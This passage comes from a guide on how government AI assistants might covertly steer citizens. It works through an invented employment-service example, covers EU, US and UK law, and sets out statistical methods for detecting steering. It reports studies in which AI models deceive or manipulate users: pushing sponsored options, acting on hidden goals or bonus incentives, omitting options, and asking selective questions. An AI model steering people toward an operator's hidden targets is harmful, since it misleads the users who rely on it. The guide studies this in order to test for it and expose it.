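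The employment service meets the first condition as soon as it launches its assistant. The best guide to the other three is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A false threat to stop a jobseeker's payments clearly qualifies. The case is harder if a jobseeker asks whether she must attend a group and the assistant replies, "Your group starts on Monday," because that may be true. But the European Commission cites a consumer law ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another,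 among the subliminal techniques. The assistant's reply is at least close to misdirection.

The deception doesn't have to be intentional. A model could break the rule if it learned to mislead people because its training rewarded doing so, as the booking assistant did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Occasional invented facts generally don't break the rule if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, though the Commission is stricter in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

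**Material distortion.** To make an informed decision, people need to know their options and the risks and benefits of each. A jobseeker who asks about refusing the course can't make an informed decision if she doesn't know that she can refuse. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can look at one person's case if the system tailors its messages. They need to show only that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it has already done so.

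Most steering by government assistants will probably escape the ban because it does not cause significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Three weeks on a useless course is a loss, but probably a modest one. If a jobseeker turned down a job to attend because she believed her payments depended on it, the harm could well be significant.

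The European Commission takes the scale of the harm into account, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. The ban might therefore not apply even if thousands of jobseekers each lost some weeks of job hunting.

The Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot shows how much this leaves out. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term benefit to health outweighs it. Even Thaler and Sunstein would reject such techniques. A health ministry could use the same reasoning to defend an assistant that did not mention sore arms when answering questions about a vaccine. The defence would be much weaker if the assistant also left out the signs of a serious reaction and a parent failed to recognise one.

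The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about the system's objectives, accurate, and respectful of people's freedom to choose. An assistant that said "The ministry wants more people to take this course" and then made an honest case for the forklift certificate should fall outside the ban.

EU consumer law does not require significant harm, but it applies to businesses dealing with consumers. A private training company that misled a jobseeker about a paid course could break that law even if the jobseeker's loss was fairly small. The law would probably not cover a ministry that misled jobseekers to fill places on a free course, although jobseekers have more reason to believe a ministry.

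### Jobseekers as a vulnerable group

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission mainly means lasting situations, such as extreme poverty, but says temporary unemployment and heavy debt may also count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it.

This helps the jobseeker in two ways. An authority only has to show that the assistant materially distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm, not that it impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A loss that most people could absorb may also be significant for someone in her position.

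But the ban applies only if the assistant exploits her situation. If the ministry told the assistant to press harder on the users who are most afraid of losing their payments, that is exploitation. If the assistant used the same mild wording with everyone and it worked better on frightened people, that isn't automatically exploitation. However, the Commission does treat operators as exploiting people if they know that their system unlawfully discriminates against a vulnerable group, know that significant harm is likely, and do nothing about it.

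A ministry would not protect itself by declining to break its enrolment figures down by group, because authorities also consider what harm the operator could reasonably have foreseen.

### When a rating becomes a social score

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring even when it causes no significant harm. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unrelated to the context the data came from, unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label such as "low commitment". Singling someone out for an extra inspection counts as worse treatment.

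One of the European Commission's examples of banned social scoring is a public labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work. Age and education are relevant to that decision, but the agency breaks the ban by also using marital status, chronic illness and addiction. The Commission compares this with a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which Poland abandoned after it was found unconstitutional. It also mentions SyRI, a fraud detection system that a Dutch court ruled unlawful in 2020. Both cases predate the AI Act, so they show that other laws can stop a scoring system, but not how authorities will apply the Act.

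Suppose the employment service rated each jobseeker's commitment from months of conversations with the assistant, and used the ratings to choose claims for review. The ministry could argue that the context was the same, because claimants must look for work and the conversations were about job hunting. It would have trouble defending the system if the rating also drew on what a jobseeker had said about her marriage, or if she lost a month's benefits because she sounded half-hearted. Having a work coach take the final decision wouldn't solve these problems if the rating had played an important enough part in it. The ministry would have to show the authorities that its practice was legitimate.

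An assistant that pushes a course without rating anybody is untouched by this ban, however misleading its answers are.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, and how much. Anyone with reason to think that an operator has broken the rules can complain to the national authority, though a jobseeker who doesn't know that the assistant steered her is unlikely to complain.

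### What an assistant in the EU has to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists public-service chatbots among the systems covered. A ministry that develops a chatbot in-house and offers it under its own name is a provider. A notice that appears only in the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Act makes an exception where people are obviously talking to a machine, but the Commission reads it narrowly, and a service open to children and older people can't rely on it.

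The notice has to disclose that the system is AI, but it doesn't have to disclose the operator's goals. "You are chatting with an AI system" would satisfy the rule even if the operator had used the system prompt to instruct the assistant to get everyone onto the course.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This disclosure is more useful. If the assistant reserves a place on Monday's course, telling the jobseeker whether it is acting for her or for the ministry might make her check the booking more carefully. But an agent could name the ministry without mentioning the enrolment target.

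Article 50 also requires labels on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, including public services. This applies only to published text, and the European Commission doesn't regard an answer that only one user can see as published. An assistant's private answers therefore fall outside the labelling rule, even though steering is hard to notice in private. The Commission adds that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects.

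Stricter duties will apply to "high-risk" systems, including some that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Operators will have to manage risks, ensure human oversight and, in many cases, assess the effects on fundamental rights. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) postponed them. The new date for systems in fields such as employment and essential services is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay doesn't affect the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI (AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

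An assistant that only explains the rules probably isn't high-risk, but one that works out whether a person qualifies for a benefit and passes the result to the office that decides could well be. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies and requires public bodies to use personal data fairly and openly. Proposed changes to the GDPR were not yet law when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

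### The American ban on covert propaganda

The oldest relevant rule in the United States bans the use of public funds for "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress hasn't authorised. Congress has long included this ban in its spending laws. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decides whether an agency has broken it.

The best example is GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted public support for its proposed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at once. The EPA's message began "Clean water is important to me" and went on to support the agency's efforts. In September 2014 it appeared on 980 accounts,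 which had about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had written the message because its name was on the page where they signed up. Their friends didn't know this, so to them it looked as if someone they knew had decided to speak up for clean water. GAO called the message covert propaganda because the agency had concealed its role from the audience it was trying to reach. The EPA replied that the message mentioned the agency and linked to its website, but GAO didn't think either of these identified the EPA as the author.

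In another campaign, the EPA offered people ready-made tweets to correct what it saw as myths about the rule. The tweets ended with the name of the agency's Twitter account, and GAO found nothing wrong with them. GAO gives agencies wide discretion to promote their own policies as long as they do so under their own name.

Now suppose that a US federal agency ran the employment service. (States run most American unemployment benefits, and a ban on federal spending wouldn't necessarily apply to them.) The agency would probably pass GAO's test for covert propaganda, which concerns hidden authorship, because a jobseeker who opens the official assistant knows whose it is. The agency could even secretly tell the assistant to mention the course at every opportunity and still pass, because that would hide only its purpose.

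The ban would matter if the agency worked through somebody else's chatbot. If it paid a private job site to have the site's assistant recommend the course as though the idea were the site's own, users would be in the same position as the 1.8 million people. GAO had earlier objected to ready-made news videos from the agency that runs Medicare for the same reason, since viewers didn't know who had made them, even though the television stations did.

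The EPA also broke a separate ban on urging the public to lobby Congress about pending bills. An official's blog post linked to the pages of two environmental groups, where the groups had put buttons inviting readers to write to Congress in support of the rule. GAO held the EPA responsible for the links it had chosen. An assistant that attaches links automatically could link to such appeals without anybody noticing, especially as pages change. The wording of one group's appeal had changed when GAO checked it again after three months. Limiting the assistant to government websites, as America.gov does, removes most of this risk.

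The consequences for the EPA were mild. GAO concluded that the agency had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending without legal authority, and told it to calculate and report the cost. In its reply nine months later, EPA (2016) still referred to "alleged violations". The cost was hard to calculate because the agency didn't track the time that staff spent on each platform. The cost of adding one sentence to a system prompt would be even harder to calculate.

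### Other federal rules

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to make sure users can report answers that break them.

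The order's exception for judgements that users can see is sensible, and it would be useful if it covered all official targets. But the order is about ideology, and a forklift course isn't ideological. The order is also aimed at suppliers, so it doesn't suit an instruction that the agency writes itself.

Neutrality is hard to define, too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* says that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, and argues that no model can be perfectly neutral. It also describes how Elon Musk disliked one of Grok's answers about threats to Western civilisation and released a version with a different answer the next day. If an agency uses Grok, its assistant's political answers could therefore change without any decision by officials, which is a good reason to have some contract terms.

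The budget office's April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI sets stricter rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. A tool that helps decide who gets a benefit would normally count as high-impact. An assistant that talks people out of claiming a benefit may have the same effect on their income, but the agency can say that those people made the decision themselves.

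The Privacy Act of 1974 controls what federal agencies do with records that they look up by a person's name or identifying number. An agency that collects information from someone has to explain why it wants the information, how it may use it, and what happens if the person refuses. The Act also restricts records of how people exercise their freedom of speech, which could cover a log of someone's political questions. However, staff of the same agency may generally see a record if they need it for their work, so the Act doesn't keep an adviser's transcripts from staff who decide on payments. The Act may not apply to anonymous chats, and it doesn't regulate what the assistant tells people.

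Americans who rely on wrong official advice have little protection. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder on a disability pension, asked how much he could earn without losing it, and navy staff gave him an out-of-date answer. He relied on it and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that mistaken advice couldn't entitle him to money that the law didn't allow. A claimant who followed a government chatbot's wrong advice would face the same obstacle.

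### Britain's records, data rules and courts

Britain has no general ban on manipulative AI. Government policy, rather than an Act of Parliament, requires central government departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public, which is why GOV.UK Chat has one. But a department could truthfully record that its assistant's purpose is to help people into work without mentioning an enrolment target.

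Data protection law requires public bodies to use personal data fairly, lawfully and openly. If the employment service used a jobseeker's reaction to past reminders to choose how to approach her next time, it would have to be able to justify this and tell her about it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but kept people's right to contest them and have a person review them. These rules would cover an automatic benefit sanction, but usually not a chatbot's advice to take a course. Data protection law also does little to restrict a slant that is the same for everybody, because the ministry doesn't need anyone's personal data to produce it.

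Case law offers more, including a British case in which officials did roughly what the assistant does in the invented example. In 2011 jobcentre staff told Cait Reilly, an unemployed graduate, that she had to take part in a scheme that included unpaid work in a Poundland shop, although the scheme was voluntary. She took the government to court, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulations behind the back-to-work schemes were invalid. It also ruled that fairness required the department to give claimants enough information about a scheme to make a meaningful case before it made a decision. Her victory was partly symbolic, because Parliament had already passed an Act validating the regulations retrospectively.

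A jobseeker misled by an assistant could try several arguments in a judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's conduct:

- **The official account of the law is misleading.** In a 2021 case about police disclosure of sex offenders' records, the Supreme Court said that a policy can be unlawful if it claims to set out the legal position in full but misstates it or leaves out something important. A court might extend this to an assistant's instructions, though one short answer doesn't claim to be a full account.
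- **The ministry used its powers for the wrong purpose.** Since a 1968 ruling on milk prices, ministers have had to use a statutory power to further the aims of the Act that created it. A power to help people into work doesn't obviously allow a ministry to discourage valid claims.
- **The ministry went back on a promise.** The promise must be clear and without qualification, so a warning that the assistant may be wrong, like the one on DWP's Work Hub, makes this difficult.
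- **The ministry never considered equality.** In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because it hadn't done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The same duty could require a ministry to check whether its assistant presses disabled people hardest. Being poor or out of work isn't a protected characteristic, however.

Judicial review is hard to use in practice. Claimants normally have to start within three months, and someone who never finds out that the assistant left something out will miss the deadline. But public bodies have a duty of candour in these cases, which requires them to give the court a full and fair account of what they did. A well-founded case might therefore reveal a secret system prompt even if the jobseeker lost.

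A ministry probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned a company and has no force in Britain, but its reasoning on this point is hard to dispute.

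### Two international texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States and Britain signed it. Under the treaty, which covers public authorities' use of AI, governments should respect individual autonomy and protect people's ability to form opinions freely. This comes closer than most rules to addressing an assistant that defends the government's record whenever someone asks about a benefit cut. But signing doesn't bind a country the way ratifying does. States also have plenty of freedom in how they carry out the treaty, and a jobseeker couldn't base a claim on it alone.

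The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published principles for the ethical use of behavioural science in public policy in 2022. Under these principles, officials should consider ethics throughout a project, from choosing which behaviour to change to monitoring the results. Nobody enforces them, so they are mainly useful to an assessor as a source of difficult questions. If a ministry claims to follow them, it should be able to produce a record of the ethical discussion it had before it gave the assistant an enrolment target.

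### The employment service under each system

The table applies these rules to six things the assistant might do. It covers only the laws described above, and some entries are predictions about points no court has decided.

| What happens | European Union | United States, federal agency | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant openly promotes the course with honest reasons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
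| It falsely threatens to stop payments | Banned if significant harm is likely | Not covert propaganda, because the source is plain | A court could well find it unlawful |
| It hides the right to refuse behind a true statement | Banned if significant harm is likely | Not covert propaganda | Open to challenge as misleading |
| It uses records to press frightened jobseekers hardest | Banned if significant harm is likely; data protection law also applies | The Privacy Act may limit use of the records, but not the pressure | Probably unfair use of personal data |
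| Officials use its ratings of jobseekers to cut payments | Banned if the data are unrelated or the penalty is excessive | Allowed with testing, oversight and appeals | Open to challenge; extra rights if no human decides |
| It mentions the course to everyone on secret instructions, but says truthfully that it is voluntary | No ban | No ban | No ban |

The last row describes the version a careful ministry would most likely choose. The assistant would make only true statements, and the jobseeker would know that she was talking to the government's AI and that she could say no. She wouldn't know that the assistant had raised the course because of a target, or that an adviser serving only her might have suggested something else. An assessor asked whether such an assistant is legal should say that it probably is, and assess separately whether it steers people covertly.

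## Test an assistant for covert steering

An assistant can steer people without breaking a law or getting a fact wrong, so reading a few of its answers can't rule out steering. Someone who suspects the employment service's assistant of steering can use five tests, listed here from the easiest to the most conclusive.

| Test | Who can run it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
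| Compare the stated purpose with the instructions and success measures | Auditors, and outsiders in part | A motive to steer, or an instruction to do so | Whether the answers changed |
| Ask matched questions | Anyone | Options that go missing when they conflict with the target | Why they go missing |
| Vary the user's profile | Anyone, unless the assistant uses official records | Different treatment of different people | Whether the difference is justified |
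| Repeat the questions on a schedule | Anyone | When the answers changed | Who changed what |
| Randomly give users the live version or a neutral one | The operator | What the live version gets people to do | Whether it did so honestly |

### Read the instructions beside the success measures

An auditor with access needs to compare the launch announcement, the dated versions of the system prompt and the reports that managers receive. For example, these documents might show that the ministry said the assistant would give faster answers, that the minister received a disappointing enrolment figure for the course in March, and that somebody added a line about the course to the prompt a week later. This comparison gives more direct evidence of intent than any other test. An outsider can usually get only the announcement and perhaps some of the reports.

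The auditor should look for commands in the prompt and for targets that it mentions as background. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested AI models on business decisions that affected a manager's bonus. In one trial, the company's projected income was $30,000 short of the level that would earn the chief executive a bonus, and closing a research programme would save $75,000. The model noted both facts in its reasoning, then recommended closing the programme, citing the lead chemist's departure and pressure on margins. Those may be good reasons, so the researchers also varied who would benefit, to help separate the influence of the bonus from ordinary caution about investment. They found that models could act on such an incentive without treating it as a conflict of interest.

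Some agencies have no reliable success measures to compare. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026), audited the tax authority's chat services for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the authority had expanded these services without reliable performance measures. The auditors also found 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information, and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot couldn't handle properly. Without reliable measures, an agency can't show that it rewards good answers, though it may not be rewarding steered ones either.

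### Ask matched questions

The tester writes pairs of questions that differ only in whether the course suits the person. In one version, a jobseeker wants warehouse work and has no forklift licence. In the other, she already has the licence and has a job interview on the day the course starts. Both end with "Should I take this course?" The tester then counts how many answers mention that she can decline without losing money.

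A good adviser would mention this option at least as often when the course is a poor fit as when it is a good one. If the assistant mentions it in 90% of answers when the course suits the person but only 80% when it doesn't, the assistant is omitting the option more often for the people who need it most.

A difference like that can also arise by chance, so the tester has to ask enough questions. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

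n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure the chance variation in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions to detect.

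For 90% and 80%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 questions of each kind. With only 50 of each, the tester would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The questions also have to be different, since asking one question 200 times only shows how the assistant answers that question.

A real gap can still have an innocent cause. The question about the interview is more complicated, and the assistant may omit details when answering complicated questions. The tester can check this by writing similar pairs of questions about something for which the ministry has no target, such as a local library's free CV workshop. If the assistant omits the right to decline only from answers about the ministry's course, complexity is a poor explanation. An auditor with access to the system prompt can run a stronger test by reversing the target in a copy of the prompt and asking all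 the questions again.

Testers can also ask for the same advice in two ways. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told AI models in the system prompt that some airlines sponsored a travel site. The models then advised a customer choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. When the customer asked them to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1%. In 1,000 matched trials, the request changed 465 recommendations from the sponsored flight to the other one and six in the opposite direction.

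A large gap between the plain answer and the answer after a table is therefore a useful warning sign. But the customer's request also told the models to choose by price, which could change some recommendations even without a sponsor. A tester should ask for the table alone and check what it leaves out. For example, a table comparing four training courses may omit the option of taking none, even when that would be best for the person asking.

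An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks, which a count of what its answers mention would miss. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping assistant to examine how a platform could ask customers about the one feature on which its favoured product does best. The customer answers truthfully and the assistant makes a fair recommendation based on her answers, but they don't include what she cares about most. An employment service's assistant could ask a jobseeker whether a certificate would help her and never ask how soon she needs to start earning. To catch this, testers can write a full set of facts for each imaginary jobseeker, reveal each fact only when the assistant asks about it, and record which ones it never asks about.

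### Check which way the mistakes go

Matched questions will also reveal outright errors, and the direction of those errors helps to separate carelessness from steering. Suppose the tester finds 40 wrong answers, and raters who don't know the purpose of the test judge that 31 of them favour the department. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7 times in 10,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

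But ruling out chance doesn't prove steering. The calculation also assumes that the 40 errors are independent. If they all came from ten faulty web pages, eight of which favoured the department, the tester would have only ten independent observations. A split at least that lopsided happens by chance about one time in nine.

It also assumes that innocent errors would favour the department and the citizen equally often. Official guidance tends to state the general rule and leave out exceptions, and many exceptions help the citizen. If 65% of innocent errors would favour the department, 31 or more out of 40 would do so about 6% of the time. The best check is to ask the same model the same questions, with the same documents but without the department's instructions. If its errors favour the department just as often, the cause is probably in the documents or the model.

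Balanced errors don't clear an assistant either, because true answers can steer too. Raters should therefore record important omissions as well as errors.

### Vary the user's profile

An assistant may steer only a minority of its users, so the tester repeats the questions as different people, changing one detail at a time. In the employment example, the most revealing detail might be "I'm really worried about losing my payments." If the assistant then recommends the course more often, or mentions the right to decline less often, it is responding to her fear rather than her prospects.

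For some profiles, the assistant's advice can be compared with an independent answer. The Dutch data protection authority did this before the 2025 election by comparing chatbots' voting advice with that of established voting aids. According to a blog post by de León, Votta and colleagues (2025), *dont ask ai for election advice*, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. For the employment service, experienced welfare advisers could agree in advance which of 100 imaginary jobseekers should take the course.

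The result would show whether the assistant's advice is lopsided but not whether anybody intended it. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the Dutch authority called the chatbots "clearly" but "not deliberately" biased.

Testing a single profile can mislead. In one of Maier and colleagues' experiments, an older OpenAI model recommended the sponsored flight 10 to 15% of the time to customers with $500, but about 90% of the time to customers with $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made hardly any difference. A tester who tried only poor customers would have thought the sponsorship had little effect.

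Outside testers can type a worry into the chat, but they can't give themselves a benefit record or a history of giving in to reminders. If the assistant uses such records, the operator would have to provide test accounts that contain them.

### Repeat the questions on a schedule

An operator can change a prompt overnight, so one good result soon goes out of date. The best design to copy is in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The MIT-led team wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, more than 12,000 in all, and put them to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that such studies should become a staple of every American election. The study cost about $33,500, on top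 of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

The mix of questions is the most useful part of the design. Some election questions, such as who would win, had answers that should change with the news, while others, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers. Another 32 questions, unrelated to elections, came from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If all the answers change at once, the company has probably updated the whole model, but if only the election answers change, it may have altered a rule for election questions.

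The team found several sudden, lasting changes. One in early October coincided with a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini, and the researchers couldn't explain it. Rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the study's Perplexity model also switched versions around then, so one possible cause is a change in the researchers' own software. A monitoring team should keep a dated log of its own changes as well as the assistant's answers.

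Two features of the study need adapting. Cen and colleagues measured how much the wording of answers changed overall, which doesn't show whom a change favours. They also queried the models directly instead of through public chatbot pages, partly because those pages limited the number of questions and could personalise answers based on earlier chats. But a government assistant's system prompt and guardrails may operate only on its public page, so testers have to ask their questions there.

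Someone monitoring the employment service's assistant could ask it 200 questions about training each week, plus 200 on a subject without a target, such as how to report a change of address. If the share of training answers that mention the right to decline drops from 90% to 80% while the other answers stay as complete as before, a general decline in quality is probably not the cause. Journalists or auditors could then ask what changed around the date of the drop.

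### What misleads testers

Random variation is the most common problem. Cen and colleagues turned the models' randomness setting to zero and still got varying answers from models without internet access. A tester should run all the questions at least twice on the first day to learn how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

If a service reuses **stored answers** for up to two hours, as America.gov may, someone who sends the same question 200 times in an afternoon could be counting the same few answers repeatedly. Rewording the question each time and spreading the requests over several days avoids this.

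When **one page uses several models**, a change in how users are routed among them can look like a change of policy. Suppose there are two models, and one model's answers mention the right to decline 95% of the time and the other's 75%. With users divided equally, testers would measure a rate of 85%. If the operator then sent nine users in ten to the second model to save money, the rate would fall to 77%. Jobseekers would be worse informed, but not because of a new instruction to steer them. Testers can ask both kinds of matched question in random order during the same hours, so that a routing change affects both.

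Raters, including AI models, can also be biased. Maier and colleagues had three AI models score the same 1,000 replies. The share scored as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with one model, and 65% and 71% with the others. A software fault distorted the results even more. The team initially gave one of these models too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blank verdicts and the measured rate was 4.7%.

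The AI raters agreed fairly well on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, but much less on whether it concealed the sponsorship. A question like "Does this answer say that the course is voluntary?" is therefore better than "Is this answer manipulative?" People should check a sample of the ratings without knowing which version produced each answer.

Finally, a tester who makes enough comparisons will find a difference by chance. With 20 user profiles and a 5% false alarm rate, a tester has a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent difference even if the assistant treats everyone alike. Even a single comparison repeated weekly would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. Testers should name their main comparison before starting, and repeat any surprising result with new questions before accusing anyone.

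### Published benchmarks and what they miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Existing benchmarks cover official information and manipulation, but none of those described here tests whether an official target influenced an answer.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to generate 22,066 questions and answers from GOV.UK pages, then tested 11 models on part of the set. Software divides each reply into separate claims and checks them against the expected answer. The score combines the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports with the share of the expected answer's facts that the reply covers.

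The researchers treat the text on GOV.UK as the only source of truth, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but hides steering. Suppose the expected answer about the training course contains four facts. An assistant that repeats only those facts gets a score of 1. Another repeats them and adds, truthfully, that half of last year's trainees were still out of work six months later. Only four of its five claims have support, so its score falls to 0.89.

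Majithia and colleagues also count a reply that gives two opposing perspectives as an abstention, or failure to answer, and exclude it from scoring. But such a reply might well be the best one for a jobseeker who asks whether the course is worth her time.

*CIVI* (2026) has a similar blind spot, because its 4,097 multiple-choice questions are based on 576 official web pages. Such accuracy tests are still worth having, since chatbots at three US agencies, including the tax authority, have handled more than 70 million interactions, according to figures cited in the paper. The Dutch framework *From Values to Benchmarks* looks beyond accuracy, but it gives the highest priority to evaluating social bias and energy use and, for now, a lower priority to political bias.

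*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns of conversation, but an AI model plays the user. This protects real people from harm, but it also means the test can't measure changes in a person's beliefs or behaviour. AI models aren't yet a good substitute for people here. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), models predicted how far conversations with a hidden motive would shift people's beliefs. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real shifts, so even the best accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

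*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most thorough published test, a set of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a version that had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

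In the policy conversations, an AI rater found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the version without those instructions. But the researchers detected no difference between the two versions in how often people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. Both versions had more effect than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

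A test that counted only manipulative cues would therefore have made the goal-only version look much safer than it was. A ministry would be far more likely to write that version. The rater also looked for only eight kinds of cue, which did not include leaving out an option.

The effects varied by subject and country, and were largest for financial decisions and smallest for health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the settings where people will use it. A good score for the underlying model is therefore weak evidence of how an employment service's assistant will behave, since that assistant has its own instructions and anxious users.

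### Give some users a neutral version

The most conclusive test is a randomised trial inside the service. The operator gives a randomly chosen holdout group a neutral version of the assistant and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the assistant.

To detect a rise in enrolment from 20% to 22% at the employment service, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.02², or about 6,500 people in each group. With 80% power, the trial would still miss a real rise of that size one time in five. The service has 100,000 users a month, more than enough to fill both groups. If everyone else kept the live version for the month, the holdout group would need only about 3,300 people.

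The trial could be smaller still if the assistant discusses the course only when people ask about it. A two-point rise among all users would mean a rise of 6.7 points among the 30,000 who ask. If the ministry randomised people when they asked, and 20% of them would have enrolled anyway, it would need only about 630 in each group. This design fails if the live version brings up the course unprompted, because the trial would leave out everyone who heard about the course that way.

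The ministry shouldn't write the neutral version alone, because officials who want more trainees may sincerely regard a little encouragement as neutral. Outside welfare advisers could write the instructions, or at least approve them.

Higher enrolment could mean that the assistant misled people, but it might just have helped willing people with the form. The trial therefore also has to measure whether people were glad they enrolled. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to this. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

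The researchers found a better measure by asking people whether they would rather keep their chosen book or take a dollar, both before and after revealing which books the study had promoted. Before the disclosure, the groups kept their books at similar rates. Afterwards, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1 point in the search group, too small a change to distinguish from zero. Most people who had wanted their book still kept it. The employment service could likewise tell trainees about the enrolment target and then ask whether they would make the same choice again.

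The overall regret rate can understate regret among the people the live version brought in. Suppose 1,300 of the 6,500 people with the neutral version enrol, and 130 of them later regret it. With the live version, 1,430 enrol and 195 regret it. The regret rate rises only from 10% to 13.6%, which a manager might dismiss. But the live version has produced 130 extra trainees and 65 extra regrets, so if it changed nothing for the people who would have enrolled anyway, half of those it brought in regret enrolling.

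The ministry should also count appeals and complaints, although they are too rare to show quickly whether the assistant is steering people. If 1% of users normally appeal against a decision about their benefits, detecting a rise to 1.2% would take about 43,000 people in each group. Even then, an unchanged number of appeals wouldn't be very reassuring, because people can't appeal against steering they haven't noticed.

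## Choose safeguards and keep them working

An assistant can pass every test in March, and someone can then add a line about the training course to its system prompt in April. The employment service therefore needs safeguards that also work between tests. Disclosure is probably the cheapest, and many experiments have tested it.

### Nudges with a warning attached

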